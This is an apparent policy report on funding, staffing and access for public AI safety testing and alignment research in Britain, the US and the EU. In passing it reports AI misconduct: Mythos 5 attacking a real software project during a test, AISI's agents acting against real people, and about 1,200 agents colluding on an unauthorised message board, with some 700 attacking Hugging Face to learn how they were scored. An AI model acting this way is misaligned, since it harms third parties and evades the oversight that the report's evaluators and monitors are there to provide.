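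This weakens the claim that only governments will pay for exploratory alignment research, since a single philanthropist gave one organisation several times as much. The public fund still isn't redundant, because the Alignment Project supported 60 teams with different ideas, while Resolution is pursuing its own leaders' ideas. A philanthropist can also change their mind, just as AISI did.

The gap matters most to researchers new to the field. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals for a future round. A mathematician who spent 2026 learning about alignment may now have nowhere obvious to apply, and a successful team could finish its project with a clear next idea but no round to apply to. Universities are also less likely to hire in a subject if the money may disappear after one round. Funders could reduce this problem by announcing several rounds at once and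 setting aside the money. The October budget gave AISI another £120 million, but it is unclear how much will go to outside researchers.

### Other ways to pay outsiders

The Alignment Project is only one way of designing a public grant programme, and several others are smaller or more specialised.

| Programme | Money | Work it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m for about 60 projects | Alignment and control | Applications closed |
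| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | Misuse, safeguards and other AI security problems | Opened March 2025 |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | 20 awards of up to £200,000 | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI failures | Applications closed |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mathematical methods for proving that AI is safe | Funding open in October 2026 |
| US National Science Foundation | Over $700m a year | AI research of all kinds, including some on safety | Continuing |

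The Systemic Safety Grants, AISI's first grant programme, fund research on what happens to hospitals, banks or power grids that use AI, rather than on how models work internally. The 20 awards, of up to £200,000 each, total at most £4 million. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes them as seed grants, meant to help start new lines of research. There is a reasonable case for public money here, because a bank has more reason to protect itself than to study how its AI system might cause trouble at other banks.

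The Challenge Fund has similar payment terms to the Alignment Project and also pairs applicants with an AISI researcher. In *Grants*, AISI asks for research that would not happen without the fund's support. This is meant to avoid crowding out, but applicants have an incentive to say they need the money. AISI could test their claims by checking which rejected projects went ahead anyway.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project but a narrower focus, on mathematical guarantees. Several of its teams, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, work on formal verification, which means proving that a program will behave as its specification requires. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including those that testers would not have tried. The hard part is specifying what "safe" means for a system that acts in the real world.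 Concentrating on one approach lets ARIA support the large teams that the approach needs, but the programme will produce fewer useful results if the approach fails. In October 2026, ARIA still listed funding for the programme as open.

The American figure is the largest in the table but the least informative about safety. The National Science Foundation spends its $700 million on basic AI research, the use of AI in other sciences, and the effects of AI on the economy and society, and it gives no separate figure for safety alongside this total. If 5 per cent went on safety, that would be $35 million a year, roughly the size of the whole Alignment Project, while 1 per cent would be $7 million, less than OpenAI's gift. The total therefore does not show that the United States spends more on safety than Britain does.

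ARIA funds Safeguarded AI and is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, so adding the two British budgets together may count some of the same money twice.

Canada has paid into the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Canada's own AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, were both founding partners. Joining such a fund saves a smaller country the expense of finding reviewers for hundreds of proposals and lets its money support good work abroad. But the country then depends on AISI to keep the fund going. When AISI dropped its plan for a second round, its partners also lost that way of funding research.

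### Grants or an in-house institute

A government can fund outside safety researchers or hire its own. Grants are slower to start. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing the winners, and the companies' own AI Safety Fund took about a year, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But AISI's staff tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer version in May. A grant committee could not have chosen a team in that time, so urgent tests of new models are better done in-house.

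Grants reach a wider range of people. AISI would struggle to persuade dozens of professors to leave their universities for a government department, but it can pay each of them for a year's work on a problem they already understand. A wide range is especially valuable when nobody knows which idea will work. Suppose that each project has a 5 per cent chance of producing an important result. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

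1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

But if the 60 projects rest on only ten ideas, and projects that share an idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fund should look for variety among proposals as well as high individual scores. This is also a reason to fund economists and cognitive scientists alongside computer scientists.

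In-house institutes have better access to models than outside researchers do. AISI offers its own staff priority access to leading models. It offers grant winners money, advice, cloud computing and credits for using models over the internet, but does not promise them access to unreleased models. This matters a good deal to researchers testing whether a new safeguard works on the most capable systems, though it matters little for Van Roy's mathematics. Grants therefore suit theory and experiments on smaller models, unless the funder can also negotiate access.

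Failed work is easier to end under a grant, at least in principle, because the agreement has an end date and the funder can stop paying sooner or ask for some of the money back if a team cannot finish. A manager at AISI can move staff off a failing project even faster, perhaps in a day, but the institute still has to pay them and find them other work. An institute may also keep a weak project going because its leaders have promised results to ministers.

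Deciding what counts as failure is harder. A team can deliver every paper on time and learn nothing important, while a team that proves an attractive idea can't work has done something useful, because others can stop trying it. Tying monthly payments to milestones is a good way to catch teams that do no work, but it may also push researchers towards safe projects with predictable results, which would defeat the purpose of a fund for exploratory research. The Alignment Project could reduce this pressure by accepting a well-documented negative result as a completed milestone.

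A good grant programme needs experts inside government, which makes the choice between grants and in-house research less clear-cut. AISI's researchers wrote the questions, read more than 800 applications and advised the winners. A government that cut its own research team to pay for more grants would save on salaries but have fewer people able to tell which proposals were worth funding.

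## How public bodies get access to company models

AISI's staff can test models before release, while its grant winners may not get access until the public does. Companies supply these models voluntarily, and Anthropic, one of those companies, released a powerful model in September 2026 without letting AISI test it first.

### From the public product to the incident log

The lowest level of access is the product that any customer can use. A tester can use it to study how often a chatbot gives false answers, or how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. But a company can close the account of anyone who keeps attacking its model.

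A model's refusals can hide its abilities, so testers who want to know what it could do if misused need a version with fewer safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had such versions for its Zero Energy test. Testers with both versions can also measure the safeguards' effect.

Deeper access covers a model's internal workings, including the numbers it computes while producing an answer and the full reasoning it writes beforehand. These can help explain why the model did something. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. According to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. AISI could not have known this from the model's actions alone. The reasoning may still have been an excuse, because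 in later experiments the model kept attacking after testers told it that the target was a real person.

Training records include earlier versions of a model, the data it learned from and the behaviour that training rewarded. Researchers need these records to find out when a fault first appeared and what caused it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

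An incident log records what a model did when something went wrong, and ideally how the company's staff and monitors responded. Researchers who have the log and the model can rerun the incident. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the record of its attack, and the model attacked the software project again in 83 per cent of runs. Three other models started from the same point did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The attack was therefore not a fluke, and the situation alone does not explain it.

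Outsiders can request the log of an incident only if they know it happened. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether they were adequate.

A company does not have to grant these kinds of access in order. For example, it can show an investigator the log of an incident without handing over the model. Open-weight models also don't follow the order, because anyone can remove their safeguards or look inside them, but the developer usually keeps the training records.

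### What a voluntary agreement has to settle

AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express. In August 2024, the American centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on testing models and reducing their risks. The full testing contracts do not appear to be public, but the institutes' work shows what they have to settle.

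The date a company supplies its model matters because difficult tests are slow. One GPT-6.2 Astra run solved Zero Energy in about five hours, but the model's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Ten runs of 42.6 hours, one after another, would take almost 18 days. AISI can do several runs at once, but its staff still have to study the records. A company that supplies a model a week before launch also leaves itself little time to fix any problems AISI finds. Testing an earlier version gives everyone more time, but the results may not fully apply to the version that customers get.

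Confidentiality protects a company's plans and stops attackers from learning about a weakness before the company has fixed it. Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, told The Star that companies try to fix the problems the institute finds and then report back. The agreement also has to settle what AISI can publish. If a company could veto a report, its customers might never hear about a fault it chose not to fix. It is unclear whether any company has a veto.

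The company also has to trust the institute to contain its model. After AISI's agents took action against real people during a test, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how the institute designs them. The institute resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September.

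Either side can end a voluntary arrangement with little formality. AISI can stop testing, and a company can decline to supply its next model without cancelling anything or announcing a dispute. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether access has ended or is just late.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

AISI had very good access for most of 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But that month US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 forced Anthropic to suspend access. By 30 June the US government had lifted the restrictions, and a limited group of approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again.

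AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 despite this limit on who could use it, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. British MPs on the science committee had already warned in July that the American restrictions showed how even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

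Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not told AISI why.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). De Zoete also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was the only model to which AISI was publicly known to have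 lost early access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An administration official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This reason is coherent, because a model that is good at finding security flaws may find them in American systems, and the government would want to fix those first.

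The official also called American review "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either the American reviews of earlier models had finished before AISI received them, or officials had not always applied the policy. Business Standard, which described the request as a change of policy, reported that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The reports do not prove that the White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access, but declined to comment on the request.

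AISI published results from its tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report. It had tested the model before the request became public, so the results did not show that AISI would get access to the next model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Argon's inclusion is weak evidence that the dispute was over, since the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he was confident about the latest models but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed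 about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Later events suggest cooperation recovered. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published their review of the Mythos 5 attack. On 1 December AISI reported that it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which it could not have done without OpenAI's help. AISI also plans to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post. But it does not appear to have said publicly whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

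Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the report of its withdrawal, and conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which AISI had been without since at least 10 September, a month before the Telegraph's report.

### When a third government objects

A testing agreement between a British institute and an American company can fail if the American government does not let the company share its model. AISI had spent three years building good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company could promise that the government would allow this.

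A British law requiring companies to supply their models would not have removed this problem. If American export controls prohibited a transfer that British law required, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. An American company would probably follow American law. AISI could instead test the model on the company's own computers in the United States, so that no copy crossed a border. But earlier in 2026 the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and a similar order might also cover such testing.

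AISI therefore needs an understanding with the American government as well as with the companies. It already works with the American centre on some evaluations. Joint tests could give both governments the results at the same time, and would also give the American government a say in when AISI could begin testing.

### Access by law

In the European Union, the law can require developers to give public bodies access to their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can order a developer to supply documents and other information. If these do not show whether the developer is obeying the rules, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's online interface or by other technical means,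 including source code.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission has issued its first binding requests for information. It can use these to obtain records that AISI could only ask for, such as the results of a company's own safety tests. But the records can only contain what the company already knows, so the Commission needs to test the model to find faults the company has missed.

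The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. A model that a company uses only internally or offers only to American customers may not be covered. These are often the newest and most capable models, and Mythos 5.1 would probably have been one of them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic proposed access in late May 2026, but the two sides argued for months over its type and scope, and American restrictions complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, although it would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The case shows that even the EU, with its large market, can wait more than three months for a model that is no longer the latest. It is not evidence that the Commission's powers are weak, because ENISA does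 not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models.

Illinois has chosen a different legal route and will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Developers will have to be examined even when no official has asked for a test, and the state will not need its own laboratory or a copy of the model. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors can see and how much of their findings they can publish.

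In Britain, Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out making it a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some pressure for legislation now comes from the industry. In November Amodei proposed principles for AI laws that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham still relied on persuasion at the end of that month, when he asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street.

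### Outsiders whom companies invite

Companies can also give deep access to private organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, documented an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

METR's August 2026 report described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined an attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

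A tester with only the finished model could not have reconstructed any of this. METR also published its report fairly quickly, about six weeks after the attack. However, METR investigated only after the attack had happened, and OpenAI could have decided not to invite it.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company and have roughly the same access as its employees. They could spot a problem during training, before it caused an incident. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

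Companies had worked with outside testers before. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its partners in testing models, including Gemini 3. Embedded evaluators would also examine how a company builds and uses its models. Apollo Research argues that this is necessary because the danger depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model is running.

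Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its monitor reads the records of every internal agent. An evaluator could list all the agents that ran in a particular week, check which the monitor covered and publish the number it missed. A single missed agent would disprove the claim. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It is preparing to carry out such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in companies paying attention to evaluators.

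Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish all of its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess, but it is paying Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with that firm.

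OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz considered this plausible, but the accord is a weaker standard than Altman's pledge.

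Governments can learn from these evaluators' reports without sending anyone into the company. But a government that relied entirely on the reports would have little say over which risks the evaluators studied.

### The cost of compulsory access

Companies may be open with AISI partly because it has little power over them, so a law requiring access could make them less open. A company might supply only what the law listed and stop offering early versions or answering informal questions. This would be a serious loss, because testers often don't know which documents or versions to ask for.

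But the law could penalise a company for refusing access and not for the faults that testers find, so companies would still have some reason to be open. It could also set a minimum, such as prompt incident reports and a chance to test each model before release, and leave deeper research to voluntary agreements. The possible loss of goodwill is a weaker objection than it was before September 2026, because goodwill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

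Compulsory access could also create security risks, though voluntary access carries the same kind of risk. Tests can go wrong, and each extra laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a model. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, on models it had by agreement, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions but identified no resulting harm in the real world. The risk depends less on whether access is compulsory than on how many bodies test a model, where they run it and which safeguards they switch off.

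A law could reduce the risk by naming a single testing body and having it work on the company's own computers. The company might then be able to watch the tests and learn how to pass the next ones, so the testers would need to keep some of their questions secret.

Governments can more easily justify forcing companies to hand over incident logs than models without safeguards. Logs may contain secrets that the government has to protect, but they can't carry out attacks. Testing such models is more dangerous and takes specialist staff, so a government should be able to show that it can do this safely before it demands them.

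| Route | Legal force | Depth | Speed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | None needed | What a customer sees, or the whole model if it is open-weight | From the day of release | High |
| Voluntary agreement, as with AISI | None | Can include unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Before release, if the company and its government allow it | Negotiated |
| Negotiated access, as with ENISA | None | A restricted model | More than three months for Mythos 5 | Negotiated |
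| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Documents, then the model if necessary | Probably slower than a willing company | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| Illinois audits | Binding from 2028 | Depends on what auditors can see | Suited to regular checks more than urgent tests | Depends on the audit rules |
| Invited investigation, as with METR | None | Detailed evidence about one incident | About six weeks for the Hugging Face attack | METR published a report |
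| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Employee-like at Anthropic, apparently less at OpenAI | Can begin during development | METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, without the company's secrets |

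## What staff and computing power a public programme needs

A public body that gets access to a model still needs people who know how to test it and enough computing power to run the tests. It may also need a secure place to keep the model and money for outside researchers. An alignment laboratory spends its money differently, because it does less testing of companies' newest models and more theory and experiments of its own.

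| Cost | Testing institute | Alignment laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers, security specialists and experts on particular dangers | Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers |
| Computing power | Repeated runs of companies' models, and a few hundred chips | AI research assistants, and chips for small and medium experiments |
| Secure facilities | Essential for holding an unreleased model or using state secrets | Seldom necessary for theory or work on public models |
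| Grants | Useful for reaching outside experts | Useful for ideas the laboratory does not pursue itself |

### What Britain and the United States spend

DSIT, the department that contains AISI, planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). It described the £240 million for those four years as enough to "maintain current operations", but rising prices and salaries would make that harder each year.

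In October 2026 the chancellor promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not specify which years the money would cover. Split equally over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. Split equally over four years from 2026–27, it would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

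The American centre, then called CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but the Associated Press still reported a budget of about $10 million at the end of November 2026.

Published comparisons put AISI's budget at about six, eight or ten times the American centre's, depending on which years they cover and what they count. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used for the £120 million.

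| AISI's budget | American centre's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66m ($89m) in 2025–26 | $15m in fiscal 2026, including half of a two-year loan | About 6 |
| £60m ($81m) in 2026–27 | $10m in fiscal 2026, without the loan | About 8 |
| £66m ($89m) in 2025–26 | $10m in fiscal 2025 | About 9 |
| £60m ($81m) in 2026–27 | $27m, the request for fiscal 2027 | About 3 |

The loan was $10 million from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The tenfold figure comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger American centre. It is probably the ninefold figure rounded up. The proposal also mentions AISI's initial £100 million, but that was start-up money, not a yearly budget.

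All of these ratios leave out related work elsewhere in government. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its $10 million came out of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. AISI's 2025–26 budget was only about 1.6 times that $55 million. The tenfold figure is therefore a fair comparison of the two testing bodies, but not of what the two countries spend on AI research.

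AISI's 100 or more technical staff had tested over 30 advanced models by the time of its department's latest annual report, DSIT (2026). A budget of £60 million is at most £600,000 per technical employee, though most of what remains after their pay goes on support staff, computing and other costs. The American centre's headcount is harder to establish. If each employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

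### The $84 million estimate

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that the American centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m |
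| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2m |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32m |

Most of this money would go on staff. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. That makes about $350,000 a person, so the money in the first four rows would pay for roughly 150 people. The institute then adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing power. If those percentages apply to the whole programme, staff and running costs come to about $71 million, contracts and grants to $7 million, and computing to $6 million.

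The think tank also priced a smaller version at $26 million, close to the White House's request. This version could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or to help set up a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks.

The estimate is useful because its assumptions are explicit, but several are open to question. It uses a single salary for all staff, which the Institute for Progress admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It also assumes that tests can last for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move to other work after building them. AISI's experience suggests otherwise, since its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, which AI models have already solved. A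 centre that has to keep replacing its tests would need more engineers for longer.

The Institute for Progress checked its staffing figures partly against AISI's, so its estimate is not independent evidence that AISI is the right size. The institute also campaigns for more money for NIST. It calls $84 million a minimum in its summary and a maximum in its appendix, so the figure is best treated as a central estimate for a broad government mandate. A centre that did only safety research could drop much of the $10.2 million for outreach and standards.

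The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. This figure helps compare the two governments' priorities, but it doesn't measure how much money the American centre needs, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, told a hearing in July that it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. The Commerce Department could find some of the money without waiting for Congress, but it would come from other NIST research. The gap between $15 million and $84 million is about 6 per cent of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories,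 and the Institute for Progress says officials have considerable freedom over most of that account.

### The price of a secure building

The $84 million has no separate item for a secure computing facility, which could cost more than running the centre for a year. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, and setup costs of another $155 million to $275 million. These are rough planning figures, since a policy fellow wrote the proposal during a six-month part-time programme.

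The centre would need to hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its maker's safeguards, so the proposal calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by foreign states. Staff could run less sensitive tests on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

A government can avoid much of this expense by testing models on the company's own computers, but the company might then watch the tests. That would matter little for a routine check of a chatbot's safeguards, but more for a test that used classified information about nuclear weapons, which the government could not show the company. A small country could reasonably skip such tests, or ask an ally to run them, before paying for its own facility.

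### Hiring people whom companies also want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector. The $195,200 in the Institute for Progress estimate is the maximum salary for ordinary federal employees. To pay a senior researcher more, NIST has to use special grades or exceptions to the usual hiring rules. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests bonuses for people who stay.

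Britain has similar problems, but AISI has had some freedom to work differently. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had eased in many ways, because officials tend to give more freedom to teams that use it well. DSIT also has an exchange programme for outside experts and a new team that recruits AI specialists into government. In August 2026 AISI appointed de Zoete, a technology founder and former government adviser, as its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

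Kratsios wants talented people to serve "tours of duty", fixed periods in government between other jobs. A researcher may accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career, and arrives with recent knowledge of how companies work. The disadvantage is the time spent learning the job. If a new tester needs six months to become fully useful, a two-year tour gives the centre 18 useful months for 24 months' pay. Each useful month costs a third more than it would without training. With a four-year tour, the extra cost is about 14 per cent.

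Irving's career shows both the appeal and the drawback of this arrangement. He left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he started in April 2024 and helped set up research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. About two years later he decided to leave, for family reasons, and move back to California, though he said he would remain an adviser to AISI. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him.

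AISI got two years of work from someone it might never have hired permanently. But when Irving and other members of the alignment team left for Resolution, AISI lost people who knew how to run its largest grant programme. A government that relies on short appointments should therefore overlap them, so that departing researchers can train their successors.

### What Resolution will spend its money on

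Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). It can count on $108 million, while the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution does not say how long the grant should last, but if it spent the full amount evenly over four years, it would have $40 million a year, about half of AISI's planned budget.

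Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical research on alignment and to check the results with experiments. It will pay well above the norm for universities and non-profits but will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It will spend heavily on AI models that help with reasoning and on chips for small and medium experiments, but it plans no large training runs. A small part of the grant will go to other researchers and to services they share.

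This is good evidence that some experienced researchers think they can do important alignment work without a frontier company's computers. Irving once thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside companies, and now calls that "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the best place for research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. But he thinks company researchers tend to mistake this part of the field for the whole, and so pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He has an interest in saying so because he runs an independent organisation, but he has worked both inside and outside companies.

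A philanthropist can also act faster than a public fund. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, compared with almost seven months for the Alignment Project, though AISI was choosing among applicants it didn't know and Coefficient Giving was backing one well-known team. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the Resolution grant Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and says the funder often encourages organisations to budget more for salaries and computing. Public bodies that want the same people will also have to compete with those budgets.

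### How much computing power the work needs

A testing institute needs far fewer chips than a company that trains models. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 model, and xAI's Colossus computer had 200,000 when the federation made the comparison in 2025.

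At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, running 128 chips all year would cost about $3.4 million, and running 512 would cost about $13.5 million. The Institute for Progress estimate includes about $6 million for computing, which falls within that range. Long tests of closed models also incur large usage fees, unless the companies donate credits.

Governments already spend much more than this on public computers. Britain launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. The government plans to expand Britain's public AI computing capacity twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It has also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Edinburgh machine could cost more than 12 times AISI's planned yearly budget.

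Safety researchers have to share public supercomputers with scientists from every other field. But a few hundred chips would be a modest request, and reserving them for safety might cost a government less than buying a separate cluster. Public supercomputers are well suited to experiments on open models, but less so to work on a company's unreleased model, because it is hard to protect the model from theft on a machine that thousands of scientists use.

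Some experiments need to be as large as the ones companies run. A researcher might want to know whether a safety method still works when a company trains its most capable model for months. The researcher cannot test that with a few hundred chips, so whether the question gets answered depends on how much computing power the company gives to safety.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

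Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a company should free up more computing power for safety by serving its customers less or by slowing its research on more capable models. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a period of very fast progress that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At the start, the company gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

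The speed of progress in the model is

speed = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here *F* is how capable the company's AI already is, and φ(*F*) is how much that AI speeds up research. *K* is the company's total computing power, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. In the main case ε is one half, so halving *x* cuts the speed of progress by about 29 per cent.

Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk of disaster at every later stage. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed.

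Taking computing power from customers reduces their service immediately but does not delay progress. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. The cheaper choice depends on how much of that freed power customers can use. In the main case, taking computing power from customers is cheaper if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the company's total afterwards. Below that share, slowing capability research is cheaper.

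The answer also changes if the company already spends heavily on research. Gan cites one leading company whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its computing costs went on something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to free computing power, even if customers could use all of it.

Gan also finds that the company should do more of its extra safety work early, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. In the main case, customers give up service worth about two months of the 18-month period. This lowers a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent.

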